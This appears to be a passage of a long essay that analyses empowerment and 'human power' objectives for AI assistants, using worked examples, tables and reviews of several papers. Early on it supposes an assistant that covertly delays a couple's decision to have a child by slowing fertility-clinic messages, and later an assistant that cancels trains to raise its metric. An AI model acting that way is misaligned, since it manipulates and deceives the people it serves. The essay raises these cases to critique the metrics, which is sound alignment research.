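The formula takes the value of the best option on the menu for each taste, then averages those values over tastes. Foster illustrates it with Kamala, who loves Bollywood films and is equally likely to want dancing or fights on a given night. A dance film is worth 5 to her on a dancing night and −5 on a fighting night. A fight film is worth −3 and 3, and an evenly mixed film is worth 0 on either night. Any one film alone has an average value of 0. The dance and fight films together are worth 4, because she can pick whichever suits her mood, while the dance and mixed films together are worth only 2.5. Adding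 the mixed film to the other two leaves the value at 4, since she would never choose it.

This is a much better account of why options matter than counting them. It explains why variety is valuable and why a third film can be worth nothing. But it requires a list of possible tastes with a probability for each, and it assumes Kamala learns her mood before she picks a film. If she had to book in advance and wanted to avoid a miserable evening, the mixed film would be the safest choice, and losing it would matter.

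### What the couple's assistant needs to know

Suppose the couple in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* can take any of 20 holidays if they remain childless, but only five if they have a child. Having the child would reduce their choice of holiday from 4.3 bits to 2.3 bits. An assistant that adds up their empowerment over time counts this loss every summer, so it has a reason to delay the child, perhaps by being slow to pass on messages from the fertility clinic.

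Describing family life in more detail wouldn't make the assistant's total reflect what a couple wants. Parents can do plenty that other people can't, like teaching a daughter to swim or arguing with her about bedtime. If the assistant included enough of these options, the total might come out in favour of having a child. It would then have a reason to encourage every couple to have children, whether or not they wanted them.

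Another answer is that the assistant doesn't need to learn this couple's goal if it considers a broad range of goals people might have. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* takes this approach and suggests that statistics about human goals could replace data about a particular person's. We can test this idea with an assistant that scores each situation by the probability that the couple can still get the outcome they want most. A holiday with the child and the same holiday without her count as different outcomes, which makes 25 outcomes in all.

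| What the assistant assumes | Both choices still open | After having a child | After deciding against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the 25 outcomes is equally likely to be their favourite | 100% | 20% | 80% |
| 60% of couples want a child, and the rest want a childless holiday | 100% | 60% | 40% |
| This couple wants a child | 100% | 100% | 0% |

The broadest prior gives the same answer as counting. Foster shows that this can happen in Arrow's formula too. If there are three options in the world, every order of preference is equally likely, and each option is scored by the number of options it beats or equals, including itself, then a menu of one is worth 2 on average, a menu of two 2.67 and a menu of three 3, whichever options are on it. A completely even prior therefore has the same problems as counting, and so does the reward theorem for effective empowerment, which spreads a person's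 possible goals evenly over states.

A prior based on population statistics does better on average, but it favours parenthood for everyone, including the 40% who don't want it. The more the assistant relies on what people usually want, the more it hinders people who want something else.

However, the first column of figures is the same under every assumption. While both choices are open, the couple can get what they want, and the assistant doesn't need to know what that is. The prior becomes a problem only when the assistant judges which choice they should make. This suggests that the assistant should protect people's options until they choose, and shouldn't rate a situation lower because they gave up options to reach it. This rule also fits what Sen calls the process aspect of freedom. In another version of Jill's story, people around her pressure her into a job, and Foster argues that she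 loses freedom even if it is the job she would have chosen anyway.

The rule still requires the assistant to understand the couple's minds well enough to recognise that they have made a decision and knew what they were deciding. A man might delete his holiday photographs because he is tired of them, or because he wrongly thinks he has a backup. He presses the same key in both cases, and an assistant that never interferes with a choice would let him go ahead.

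The assistant also can't protect every option. With one free afternoon, it can look for cheap flights or a nursery, and to choose, it needs some idea of which the couple are more likely to use. *A Fair Objective* mentions a compromise in which the assistant starts with a broad prior and updates it as it learns about the person. That seems sensible, but the more it updates, the closer it comes to ordinary goal inference, with its risk of guessing wrong.

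### One room, two descriptions

Before outcomes can be weighed, someone has to list them, and people divide the world up differently. The discussion so far has covered only the weighing and has taken the list as fixed.

Suppose an assistant has time for one job in a cold room. It can repair the boiler, which would let the owner choose between 15°C and 21°C, or install a dial that sets the temperature anywhere from 15.000°C to 15.999°C in steps of a thousandth of a degree. A physicist who records temperature to three decimal places would count two options with the boiler and a thousand with the dial. But the owner only distinguishes cold from comfortable, and every setting on the dial is cold, so the boiler gives her two options and the dial gives her one.

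| | Physicist's description | Owner's description |
|---|---|---|
| Repair the boiler | 2 states, 1 bit | 2 states, 1 bit |
| Install the dial | 1,000 states, about 10 bits | 1 state, 0 bits |

An assistant that used the physicist's description would install the dial and leave her shivering. It could choose the wrong job even if it had the right physics, knew every action available to her and calculated her empowerment perfectly.

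Information theory puts a limit on this kind of error. Let $f$ be the rule that turns the physicist's states into the owner's, so that $f(15.204) = \text{cold}$. Then

$$I(A ; f(S)) \le I(A ; S),$$

where $A$ stands for her actions and $S$ for the state that follows. Merging states can't increase the information her actions carry, so the assistant's figure is never lower than the figure in her terms. It can still rank two jobs the wrong way round, as it does here.

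Even this limit fails if the owner draws a distinction that the assistant's description lacks. Suppose she keeps kosher and has two identical frying pans, one for meat and one for dairy. When both are clean, the difference is what each has cooked before, and a record of the room as it is now could leave that out, however detailed it is. An assistant relying on that record could mix up the pans while tidying and see no change in her options, although she might no longer be willing to use either pan.

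Perhaps the assistant could learn her categories by watching her. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* claims that effective empowerment favours the states a person wants to reach over others she could reach, because it uses her actual behaviour. That would help if she ignored the dial. But if she spins it every morning without caring where it lands, her actions still carry about 10 bits of information about the temperature, and the dial scores as highly as before.

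### The pointers problem

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, described the general difficulty in his 2020 essay *The Pointers Problem*. He starts from the fact that people value things in their own model of the world, including many things they never observe directly. For example, a woman might infer that her father is happy from how cheerful he sounds on the phone, but she wants him to be happy, and would want that even if she never heard from him again. To help her, an assistant has to find whatever in its own model corresponds to "my father is happy" in hers. The pointers problem is to say what that is, if it exists.

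There may be several candidates, such as her father's smile, his cheerful voice and his answer when someone asks how he is. In ordinary life these tend to go together, so an assistant could pick the wrong one and still do well for years. The mistake would matter once the assistant found a way to change his answer without changing how he feels.

The assistant's model may also contain nothing that matches the thing a person cares about. Suppose a man wants the ghost in his attic to be at peace. An assistant whose model has no ghosts could keep the attic quiet, tell him that there is no ghost, or try to find out what he is really worried about. His wish doesn't settle which of these would help him. A more accurate model of the world doesn't settle it either, and might make a match harder to find. An assistant that tracked every atom in the house could predict everything the man says about the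 ghost and still have nothing in its model that corresponds to it.

An assistant that widens a person's options doesn't have to identify her goal or know which outcomes she prefers. But to count her options in her own terms, it has to match every distinction that could matter to her, whereas pursuing a single goal requires matching only one of her concepts.

Unlocking a door gives someone more options under almost any description of the house, so a rough match is good enough. The description matters when the assistant has to trade one set of options for another, as with the boiler and the dial, or might destroy a distinction without noticing, as with the pans.

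*A Fair Objective* suggests drawing its set of possible human goals from large language models, which learn from text that people have written. This is reasonable, because such text is full of human concepts, and a model trained on it has probably learned that people care whether a room is comfortable. The paper also warns that a badly chosen level of detail or set of goals could produce a "convenient" but inaccurate model. And no collection of text records which of two pans in a particular kitchen is for dairy, so the assistant would have to ask.

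Wentworth's essay diagnoses the problem but doesn't offer a general method for finding the match. It does show that predicting people well is not enough, because the assistant also has to know which parts of its predictions those people care about.

### Keeping two models

Research on automated planning offers a practical way to handle part of the mismatch. In 2017, Tathagata Chakraborti and colleagues proposed *model reconciliation*, in which a robot keeps its own model of the task and a second model that it thinks the person has. Each model lists the starting facts, the goal, and what each action requires and changes. A plan that is best in the robot's model can look foolish in the person's, so the robot uses the differences between the models to work out what to tell her.

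One of their examples is a robot that has to tuck in its arm and lower its body before it can drive. Somebody who doesn't know this expects it to pick up a block, drive across the room and put the block down, so when it stops to tuck in its arm, she thinks the step is wasted. The robot looks for the smallest set of changes to her model of it that would make its plan seem best to her. Here it only needs to tell her that it can't drive with its arm out.

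The shortest explanation may stop working as she learns more. If she later learns that the robot must also lower its body, but doesn't know that tucking in the arm does this automatically, the plan will look wrong again, this time because a step seems to be missing. Chakraborti and colleagues therefore also look for explanations that hold up whatever else she learns about the robot's model. These can be longer, so the robot has to balance brevity against robustness.

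The second model, which represents the world as the person sees it, is the useful one for widening her options. With only its own model, the assistant can calculate what she could do in the world as the assistant sees it. Adding the second lets it also calculate what she thinks she could do and find the facts that account for the difference, so it doesn't have to teach her everything it knows.

The method assumes that the robot starts with a reasonably good copy of the person's model, which is itself hard to get, and that the two models use the same vocabulary. The models can differ on whether driving requires a tucked arm because both have terms for driving and for the arm. If the assistant in the kosher kitchen has a term for "clean pan" but none for "dairy pan", no list of changes written in its vocabulary can express what the owner knows that the assistant doesn't.

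## What happens when the person is wrong about their options?

Suppose the last four trains of the evening are about to leave a station, for Leeds, York, Hull and Derby. A woman on the concourse can take only one, and the assistant at the station doesn't know which of the four cities she wants to go to. Her empowerment is $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits, because she has four actions that lead to four different places. It would be 2 bits whatever she believed about where the trains go.

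To measure what her beliefs do to her options, we need a formula that refers to goals, though not to the one she actually has. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, propose one, and it is the individual power that Ruiz-Serra and colleagues compared with empowerment. For every goal $g$ she might have, let $V(g)$ be the probability that she achieves it. Her power is then

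$$W = \log_2 \sum_g V(g)^{\zeta}.$$

The exponent ζ sets how much reliability matters. With the suggested value, ζ = 2, a goal she would certainly achieve adds 1 to the sum, and one she would achieve half the time adds ¼. If she is sure to achieve whichever of four goals she has, $W$ is 2 bits, the same as her empowerment.

A person may estimate her chance of success differently than the assistant does. Her *believed power*, calculated from her own estimate, is how many goals she could attain if the world were as she believes. Her *effective power* is how many she would attain in the real world, acting on the beliefs and abilities she has. Heitzig and Potham don't use these names, but their formulas keep the two estimates separate, and they reward the assistant for what she would really attain.

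With a correct timetable, she boards the right train whichever city she wants. Every $V$ is 1, so her believed power and her effective power are both 2 bits. If the printer swapped Leeds and York, she still expects to reach any of the four cities, so her believed power is still 2 bits. But she will end up in York if she wants Leeds, and in Leeds if she wants York. She reaches the city she wants only if it is Hull or Derby, so her effective power is $\log_2 2 = 1$ bit.

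Without a timetable or any signs, she has to guess. Her chance of reaching the city she wants is ¼, so the sum is $4 \times (\tfrac14)^2 = \tfrac14$ and her effective power is −2 bits. She knows she is guessing, so her believed power is also −2 bits. Her empowerment is still 2 bits, because the trains haven't changed.

Finally, suppose she has the correct timetable again and the railway adds a fifth train, to Carlisle, without announcing it. Her empowerment rises to $\log_2 5 = 2.32$ bits. She won't board a train she hasn't heard of, so the goal of reaching Carlisle contributes nothing to the sum, and her effective power stays at 2 bits.

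| | Empowerment | Believed power | Effective power | Effective empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct timetable | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Leeds and York swapped | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| No timetable | 2 | −2 | −2 | 2 |
| Unannounced fifth train | 2.32 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The last column applies the formula from *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* to this example, which does not appear in that paper. For a single choice, effective empowerment is the amount of information her choice of train gives about the city she arrives in. If she boards each of the four trains equally often, that is 2 bits. The unannounced train doesn't change this number because she never boards it, which is an improvement on ordinary empowerment. But the swapped labels don't change it either, because her choice of train still determines where she arrives and the formula has no term for where she wanted to go.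 The adult with the two boxes lost all his effective empowerment through a false belief only because the belief made him do the same thing every time.

Effective power also measures the value of information. Correcting the swap is worth 1 bit to her, announcing the Carlisle train 0.32 bits, and giving her a timetable when she has none 4 bits. The assistant can calculate these values without knowing where she wants to go, because the sum covers every city. It must know what she believes, though, because her beliefs determine whether she would reach each one. It can leave some of her mistakes alone. For example, if she thinks the Hull train is blue when it is green but would still find the right platform, correcting her is worth 0 bits.

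The −2 for guessing is harder to accept. Suppose the assistant can't tell her where the trains go but can cancel them. If it cancels all but the Derby train, she is certain to end up in Derby, and her effective power rises from −2 bits to 0. If she is equally likely to want any of the four cities, her chance of getting what she wants is one in four before and after. With ζ = 1, both situations would score 0. Heitzig and Potham use a higher exponent because they want the assistant to reduce uncertainty. They would say, for example, that someone who can choose between two certain outcomes has more power than someone who can choose between two coin tosses. That is reasonable if certainty lets people plan, but it also gives an assistant that can't explain the options a reason to remove them.

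### How the assistant calculates effective power

Heitzig and Potham's calculation begins with how good each action looks to her. If she is in state $s$ with goal $g$, the value she expects from action $a$ is

$$Q^m(s,g,a) = \mathbb{E}_{a_{\text{others}} \sim \mu} \; \min_{a_R} \; \mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[\,U(s',g) + \gamma V^m(s',g)\,\big].$$

$U$ is 1 if the next state $s'$ fulfils her goal and 0 if it doesn't, and $V^m$ is her estimate of her chances from there on. μ represents her beliefs about what other people will do. The minimum means that she expects the assistant to take the worst action still open to it. Heitzig and Potham assume this to encourage the assistant to commit itself in advance, not because they think it is realistic.

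The assistant uses these values to predict her behavior. It expects her to act out of habit some of the time and otherwise to be Boltzmann-rational with respect to $Q^m$. It makes a separate prediction for each goal on its list.

It then works out what that behaviour would achieve:

$$V^e(s,g) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,U(s',g) + \gamma V^e(s',g)\,\big].$$

This average uses her predicted behaviour but replaces her expectations about everyone else with the assistant's predictions, including its prediction of its own actions. Putting $V^e$ into the formula for $W$ gives her effective power, while using $V^m$ instead would give her believed power, apart from the pessimism about the assistant.

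We can fit the misprinted timetable into this scheme by treating her mistake as one about the drivers. She believes the driver on platform 1 is going to Leeds, so when she wants to go to Leeds, boarding that train has a $Q^m$ of 1 and she boards. The assistant knows the driver is going to York, so $V^e$ for Leeds is 0.

The assistant never estimates which goal she has, but to calculate $V^e$ it needs her expectations about other people, her habits, how often she acts on them, and how reliably she chooses when she isn't acting on habit. Heitzig and Potham describe their metric as mostly structural, meaning it depends on which actions lead to which states and requires little understanding of what those states mean to people. They name her habits and expectations as the main exceptions.

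### When she is wrong about the world

Treating the timetable error as a mistake about drivers was a workaround for a limit in the main version of the metric. The average over $s'$ in $Q^m$ uses the true probabilities, so the metric can represent her being wrong about what people will do, but not about what state the world is in or how it works. If the trains drove themselves, it couldn't represent her being wrong about where they were going.

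Heitzig and Potham's supplement offers one possible extension to situations that nobody can observe in full. The person's behaviour depends on a memory $m$ of everything she has observed, which gives her a probability for each state the world might be in. This ought to allow for false beliefs, but the formula for $V^e$ also draws the state of the world from her memory. It therefore calculates her believed power, which is what she would attain if the world were as she believes.

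Suppose she thinks that one timetable in a hundred has Leeds and York swapped. If she follows the timetable, her chance of reaching either city is 0.99 by her own estimate, and the formula gives her 1.99 bits. This score is the same whether her timetable is correct or misprinted, even if the assistant has seen the trains and knows which it is. Telling her the truth raises the score to 2 bits in both cases, so the assistant gains as much from confirming a correct timetable as from correcting a wrong one, even though her real gain from the correction is a full bit.

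A seemingly simple repair is for the assistant to predict the person's behaviour from her memory, then use its own knowledge of the world to work out where that behaviour leads. This requires two descriptions of the situation, as in model reconciliation.

### How many options should it offer?

People with all the facts can still choose badly and fail to get what they want. Heitzig and Potham therefore argue that an assistant should not offer as many options as possible.

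Suppose it can offer a menu of any size $k$, where each option is certain to achieve a different goal. For whichever goal she has, the right option is worth 1 to her and the others are worth 0. If she is Boltzmann-rational, she picks the right one with probability

$$V = \frac{e^{\beta}}{e^{\beta} + k - 1},$$

and her effective power is $W = \log_2 k + \zeta \log_2 V$. Each extra option adds a goal that she could achieve, but it also adds one more way to choose wrongly, which lowers her chance of achieving all the others. To find the best size, treat $k$ as a continuous quantity and set the derivative of $W$ to zero. This gives $1/k = \zeta/(e^{\beta} + k - 1)$, and therefore

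$$k = \frac{e^{\beta} - 1}{\zeta - 1}.$$

With ζ = 2, the best menu has about 6 options for someone with β = 2 and about 19 for someone with β = 3. The table shows what happens at β = 2 as the menu grows.

| Options | Chance of picking the right one | Effective power | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88% | 0.63 bits | 1 bit |
| 6 | 60% | 1.09 bits | 2.58 bits |
| 20 | 28% | 0.65 bits | 4.32 bits |
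| 100 | 7% | −1.05 bits | 6.64 bits |

Even with the best menu, she gets the wrong thing four times in ten. With ζ = 2, her success rate at the best menu size is much above one half only when β is small.

Bounded rationality alone doesn't limit menu size, although Heitzig and Potham attribute the limit to it. With ζ = 1, the sum inside the logarithm is $k e^{\beta}/(e^{\beta} + k - 1)$, which keeps rising as the menu grows, however unreliable the person is. The gain from covering another goal always outweighs the extra mistakes. The limit appears only when ζ is greater than 1, so it also depends on how much weight the designer gives to reliability.

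The result also relies on a particular model of mistakes. In the Boltzmann formula, every wrong option is equally tempting, and a longer list always leads to more errors. But someone looking up Leeds in an alphabetical timetable is hardly more likely to end up in York if the timetable lists forty other cities. Heitzig and Potham allow β to vary between situations, which gives the assistant a reason to seek out situations where the person chooses well. The assistant could then sort the timetable instead of shortening it.

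Sometimes the same reasoning leads the assistant to withhold an option. In one example, it can give someone a pill that would put her in a permanent coma. Having the pill slightly increases her power, because it adds a coma to the outcomes she can bring about, but taking it would end almost all her other options. If she can otherwise achieve 100 goals and the assistant gives her future a lot of weight, it provides the pill only if the chance that she takes it in any one period is below about one in a million. Most people would agree with that decision, but the calculation uses only the probability that she takes the pill, so it treats taking it by accident the same as taking it after years of thought.

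### A locked door

Heitzig and Potham tested the metric in a small gridworld. A simulated person wants to reach a square behind a locked door that she can't open. The robot doesn't know which square she wants, so it counts every open square as a possible goal. In the first phase of training, a program learns to predict how she would try to reach each square. In the second, the robot uses these predictions to calculate her power and learns to increase it.

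They trained the robot five times with different random seeds. In all five runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of her way. The last step is encouraging because a robot standing in the doorway would still have blocked her.

This shows that the robot can learn from the metric, but not that accounting for her beliefs improved its help. An assistant that maximised ordinary empowerment would also have a reason to unlock the door, since she could then reach more squares. In addition, the simulated person had no false beliefs for the robot to correct.

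A better test would use an unlocked door that she thinks is locked. The box experiment can be adapted similarly. Suppose the adult who gives up at the first of two unlocked boxes might want either to get the toy or to have that box open. He would achieve only one of the two goals, so his effective power is 0 bits. If someone points to the other box, he can achieve either goal, and his effective power rises to 1 bit. Pointing doesn't increase his empowerment, so an assistant that maximised empowerment would have no reason to do it.

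### The version built on axioms

In 2026, Heitzig and Potham returned to the metric in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* and derived most of it from axioms. They replaced $V$ with a *capability* $C$, which is 1 once she has achieved the goal and otherwise γ times the average capability in the next state. Because γ is less than 1, the longer she has to wait to achieve the goal, the lower her capability.

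When options are measured by capability, how much a false belief reduces a traveller's options depends on whether she finds out in time. Suppose there were later trains, so that if she landed in York by mistake she could still get to Leeds, but the delay cut her capability from 1 to 0.8. The swapped timetable would then leave her with $\log_2(1 + 1 + 0.8^2 + 0.8^2) = 1.71$ bits, compared with 1 bit when she had only one chance.

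To combine her capabilities across goals, they propose several axioms, including these:

- Only the levels of capability matter, not which goals they belong to.
- Adding a goal that she cannot reach changes nothing.
- Shifting capability from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one increases her power.
- Delaying every goal by the same factor does not change which of two situations gives her more power.
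- If two situations have nothing to do with each other, her power in both together is the sum of her power in each.

Together with continuity and an independence condition, these leave only the formula $\log_2 \sum_g C(g)^{\zeta}$ with ζ greater than 1, up to a choice of units. The proof is related to that of Pattanaik and Xu's theorem that freedom is the number of options. If every goal is either certain or impossible, the formula counts the goals she can attain. The objections to counting options then also apply to counting goals, because a goal nobody cares about adds as much as one that people would give years of their lives for.

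The third axiom causes the problem with the cancelled trains. Cancelling every train except the one to Derby turns four chances of ¼ into one certainty, and the axiom requires this to count as an increase in power. Anyone who thinks the cancellation does her no good has to reject the axiom.

The axioms do not determine the exact value of ζ, so Heitzig and Potham choose 2 for symmetry. If she can bring about any of $k$ outcomes, her power is $\log_2 k$. With ζ = 2, her power is $-\log_2 k$ if chance alone picks the outcome and 0 if the outcome is fixed in advance. They interpret the negative score to mean that all the power belongs to nature. But when she guesses among four trains that each have a fixed destination, only her own choice is random, and the score of −2 bits comes entirely from her ignorance.

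In this version, every state must fulfil at least one goal on the list, so her power cannot be negative. If being at the station counts as one, the sum for guessing becomes $1 + \tfrac14$ and her power is 0.32 bits, ignoring the delay of the journey. The correct timetable gives 2.32 bits and the swapped one 1.58, so the order is unchanged.

The list of goals also affects the results. In 2025, Heitzig and Potham defined a goal as a set of states. They argued against treating each single state as a goal, partly because describing the world in finer detail would then change a person's power. For example, the dial with a thousand cold settings gives its owner power if every temperature counts as a goal, but none if the only goals are a cold room and a comfortable one. The 2026 paper nevertheless suggests single-state goals as an alternative, because a separate list of goals might be badly chosen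 or open to manipulation. The axioms don't determine which definition is better.

### Where would the model of her behaviour come from?

The 2026 paper takes a *goal-conditioned policy* as given and no longer builds in a particular account of how people decide. The policy gives the probability of each action in each state for every goal she might have. This approach handles the misprinted timetable better than either version from 2025. If the policy has her board the York train when she wants Leeds, the formula uses her actual destination, York, and gives the correct value of 1 bit. Her mistake can be about drivers, tracks or anything else, as long as the policy reflects what it makes her do.

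Somebody still has to supply the policy. An appendix suggests a mixture of habit and Boltzmann-rational choice, like the one in the 2025 paper. It notes that language models already contain some information about social norms, and that β might be inferred from observation, citing a study that classifies mental workload from electrical activity in the brain. Training the assistant's world model is outside the paper's scope. The paper announces a companion paper on estimating the metrics at scale and testing them empirically, but that one does not seem to have appeared yet. The planned algorithms are for worlds too large to calculate exactly, so they may still assume that someone has provided a model of human behaviour.

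To learn from a passenger's past journeys what she does when she wants to reach Leeds, the assistant needs to know which of those journeys were attempts to get there. If she boarded a train and got off in York, she may have wanted York or she may have misread the sign. So even a metric that doesn't require her current goal seems to need data in which somebody has already identified her past goals. A railway might have such data, because passengers buy tickets that name their destinations, but most records of people's behavior don't include their goals.

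Even a perfect record of a person's journeys would leave gaps. Suppose a passenger commutes to Hull every day and has never been anywhere else. Her effective power depends on what she would do if she wanted to go to Leeds, York or Derby, and her journeys to Hull provide no evidence about that. Statistics about other passengers could fill the gap if everyone used the same timetable, but they would mislead the assistant if only her copy had a misprint.

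Knowing what she believes would be much more useful here than a longer record. If the assistant knows she relies on the misprinted timetable, it can predict which train she would take to each of the four cities, including the three she has never visited.

The assistant also has to predict how she would react to information. Announcing the Carlisle train is worth 0.32 bits only if she would board it after hearing about it. A policy learned entirely from evenings without announcements doesn't cover that situation. If the assistant assumes she would behave as usual, the announcement will seem worthless and the assistant will have no reason to make it.

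## What changes when the person models the assistant, and when other people are present?

An assistant is harder to plan around than a train with a fixed route, because a person has to predict what the assistant will do, and she may predict wrongly. Suppose a robot will fetch anything she points at, but nobody has told her. She could get a cup of tea by pointing at the kettle, but she has no reason to try. To notice the problem, the robot has to represent what she thinks it will do. Psychologists call a belief about somebody else's belief *second-order*.

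### Labelled buttons

Heitzig and Potham consider a small case. A robot can do task A or task B. A person wants one of them, but the robot doesn't know which. She has two buttons. The robot could do one of the tasks without waiting for her. It could tell her which task it will do for each button and commit to doing so. Or it could plan the same responses and keep them secret.

Once the robot has settled its plan, each button leads to a different task whether or not she knows it, so ordinary empowerment is 1 bit with or without the labels. Her effective power does change with the labels, because it depends on her chance of achieving each goal she might have. The table assumes that she always takes the best action she can identify and that ζ = 2.

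| What the robot does | Success if she wants A | Success if she wants B | Effective power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does A immediately | 100% | 0% | 0 bits |
| Labels the buttons and keeps to the labels | 100% | 100% | 1 bit |
| Plans the same responses in secret | 50% | 50% | −1 bit |

The labels help her whichever task she wants, so the robot can choose to provide them without estimating her goal.

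The robot models her as expecting the worst action it could still take, so both unlabelled buttons look worthless to her and she picks one at random. A binding promise rules out some of the robot's possible actions, and the worst of those left can't be worse than before. Heitzig and Potham point out that she would also pick at random if she thought the two responses equally likely, so her pessimism makes no difference in this example.

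The pessimism matters when she could manage without the robot. Suppose she is on a ladder and can climb down slowly or step off and let the robot catch her. If the robot has promised nothing, it predicts that she will climb down. A person who trusts it too much may step off anyway, and the robot will have underestimated the danger. The assumption encourages the robot to make promises, but it also keeps the robot from predicting when people will mistakenly rely on promises that were never made.

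They also argue that, in general, if the only person present is fully rational and the robot can bind itself to any plan at the start, the robot does best to announce the plan it would have followed anyway. The proof compares what she can achieve in each state with and without the announcement, but it seems to leave out how the announcement changes which states she ends up in. Someone who knows that the robot will open the door to the roof may go up there and get stuck. A robot that counts her later power as well as her present power could therefore do better by staying silent.

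Most plans are too long to explain. If the robot has only a few buttons, Heitzig and Potham suggest labelling them with the plans that together best cover the person's possible goals. The robot could start with a few random goals and find the best plan for each. It would then assign every other goal to the plan that serves it best, revise the plans, and repeat until little changes. These groups make sense for the robot because one plan serves every goal in a group, but they may not match any category the person would recognise, and then she won't learn much from the labels.

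### Asking for confirmation

A robot that takes orders also has to decide whether to act on the first one. In Heitzig and Potham's minimal model, a person orders A or B and names the wrong one 10% of the time. The robot acts only when she has given the same answer a set number of times in a row, and otherwise it starts again. When she is fairly patient, with a discount factor of 0.99 per step, the best policy is to ask twice after the original order and then obey.

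The third column below follows their formula, which discounts only the rounds that fail, so questions she answers consistently add no discount. The last column counts every question as a step of delay.

| Questions after the order | Chance of the wrong task | Discounted success, their formula | Discounted success, all delays counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0.900 | 0.900 |
| 1 | 1.2% | 0.984 | 0.974 |
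| 2 | 0.14% | 0.988 | 0.968 |
| 3 | 0.015% | 0.980 | 0.951 |

With all delays counted, one question is best. Either way, the first question brings nearly all the benefit.

The robot would ask an impatient person no questions, and a very patient one more and more. It also asks more questions if it cares about the person's later power, because she can still change her mind until it acts. It eventually obeys, because an order it never carried out would give her no option.

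The model treats errors as independent slips, like hitting the wrong key. Repeating the question doesn't help the passenger with the misprinted timetable, because she will confirm each time that she wants the train on platform 1. She needs to hear that the train goes to York. An assistant that knows only how often she makes mistakes can't tell which kind of question would help.

### People who teach and people who simply act

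A person may behave differently when she knows that an assistant is learning from her. Suppose a robot knows that it may walk on the pavement and is watching someone to find out whether it may also walk on the grass. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, call her *literal* if she walks to her destination without trying to teach the robot. If walking on the grass is allowed, she is as likely to take the grass as the pavement. She is *pedagogic* if she chooses her route to teach the robot, so she deliberately walks on the grass whenever it is allowed.

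If she takes the pavement, the robot's conclusion depends on whether it assumes she is literal or teaching. Suppose it starts with even odds that the grass is forbidden. If it assumes she is literal, it should raise that probability to two-thirds. If it assumes she is teaching, it should be certain, because a teacher would have used the grass if it were allowed, but that certainty is unfounded if she was only walking to work.

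Milli and Dragan prove that this mistake is never less costly than the opposite one. Let $H_0$ be the literal person and $R_0$ the robot that responds best to her. Let $H_1$ be a person who teaches $R_0$ and $R_1$ the robot that responds best to that teacher. If $U$ is the payoff that person and robot share, as in an assistance game, then

$$U(H_0,R_1) \le U(H_0,R_0) \le U(H_1,R_0) \le U(H_1,R_1).$$

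The first inequality holds because $R_0$ is the best response to $H_0$. The second holds because teaching $R_0$ does at least as well as ignoring it, and the third because $R_1$ is the best response to $H_1$. So treating a teacher as literal does at least as well as treating a literal person as a teacher. The theorem doesn't give the size of the gap. If people teach as the model assumes, expecting them to teach is best.

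Milli and Dragan used routes from an earlier experiment by Mark Ho and colleagues to see what happens with real people. Sixty online participants moved through a grid with tiles in three colours. Each colour was either safe or deducted points. Some participants earned points only for their own route. The others knew that a learner would study their route and that the learner's points would be added to their bonus. These teachers were more likely than the first group to visit several safe colours and to loop over safe tiles.

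Two programs then tried to work out from the routes which colours were safe. The program that assumed teaching did worse with ordinary walkers than the literal program did with teachers, as the theorem predicts. It also did slightly worse than the literal program with teachers, though that difference could be due to chance. With simulated teachers who followed the model exactly, it did better than the literal program. Real teachers evidently behave differently, and 30% of them fitted the literal model better. Simulating that mixture lowered the teaching program's accuracy to 90%, which was still higher than the literal program's, so the mixture doesn't explain most of its poor performance with real teachers.

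A model that mixed the two kinds of behaviour predicted the teachers' routes far better, but a program that used it inferred the colours no better than before. Milli and Dragan explain how this can happen with an abstract example, which we can restate using drinks. Over nine mornings, a woman wants tea three times and coffee six times. When she wants tea, she reaches first for the tea tin twice and the kettle once. When she wants coffee, she reaches first for the kettle twice and the coffee jar four times.

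One model has these frequencies right. It has her going to the kettle a third of the time whichever drink she wants, so an assistant that starts from even odds learns nothing when she does. A second model wrongly has her going to the kettle on two-thirds of coffee mornings. It predicts her actions worse, but an assistant using it correctly favours coffee by two to one when she reaches for the kettle. The model's mistake about the coffee jar does no harm, because going to the jar still shows that she wants coffee. The example depends on starting from even odds, since an assistant that knew how often she drinks coffee would do just as well with the accurate model. Still, a model can gain a lot of predictive accuracy on actions that reveal nothing new about what somebody wants.

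Assistants that never infer a goal have a version of this problem. If a person circles over safe tiles to communicate something, an assistant that estimates her abilities from her routes will underestimate them because the route is inefficient. Milli and Dragan suggest that simpler robots might be better if people find them easier to teach.

### Two cooks with models of each other

Researchers call it *mutual theory of mind* when a person and an assistant reason about each other. *Mutual Theory of Mind in Human-AI Collaboration* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studied this in a burger-making game based on *Overcooked*. Each participant played three games with an agent that had a theory-of-mind module and three with an agent that didn't. The module prompted a language model, GPT-4o mini, to describe the person's habits from the record of play and suggest how the agent could adapt. The researchers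 also divided participants into four groups by who could send messages. Of 80 participants, 68 provided usable data. The table gives the average of each team's best score.

| Who could send messages | Agent without the module | Agent with the module |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 163.75 | 165.00 |
| Agent only | 168.53 | 169.71 |
| Person only | 175.59 | 168.53 |
| Neither | 177.22 | 180.83 |

The module had no significant effect on the score, but people agreed somewhat more strongly that the agent with the module understood them. Communication did affect the score, and teams scored highest when nobody could send messages. Most participants who could send messages averaged fewer than one per game. They said writing messages got in the way of cooking, and those who received messages found them hard to pay attention to.

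Unlike in the case of the buttons, reading a label takes time in a busy kitchen, and people could learn the agent's plans by watching it. An agent that always chops lettuce while its partner fries beef is predictable without sending any messages. Some participants also noticed that the agent's messages did not match its actions, which gave them another reason to ignore them.

The study shows what one early system could do, but it is weak evidence about whether an assistant benefits from understanding its partner. The prompt covers which orders the person does first and which jobs she prefers, but not what she might be wrong about. When the researchers paired the agent with a fixed program, it averaged 136 points with the module and 115.5 without. They call this a significant improvement, but each average comes from ten games with widely varying scores, so the gap could easily be luck. GPT-4o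 mini was a small model even in 2024, and it responded too slowly to choose each move, so much of the play followed predefined rules.

### Help that takes options from someone else

So far the assistant has had one person to think about. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* adds a bystander, who shares the space but whom the assistant isn't trying to help. Let $J_B$ be the bystander's effective empowerment over time. The *disempowerment* that a trained assistant causes is

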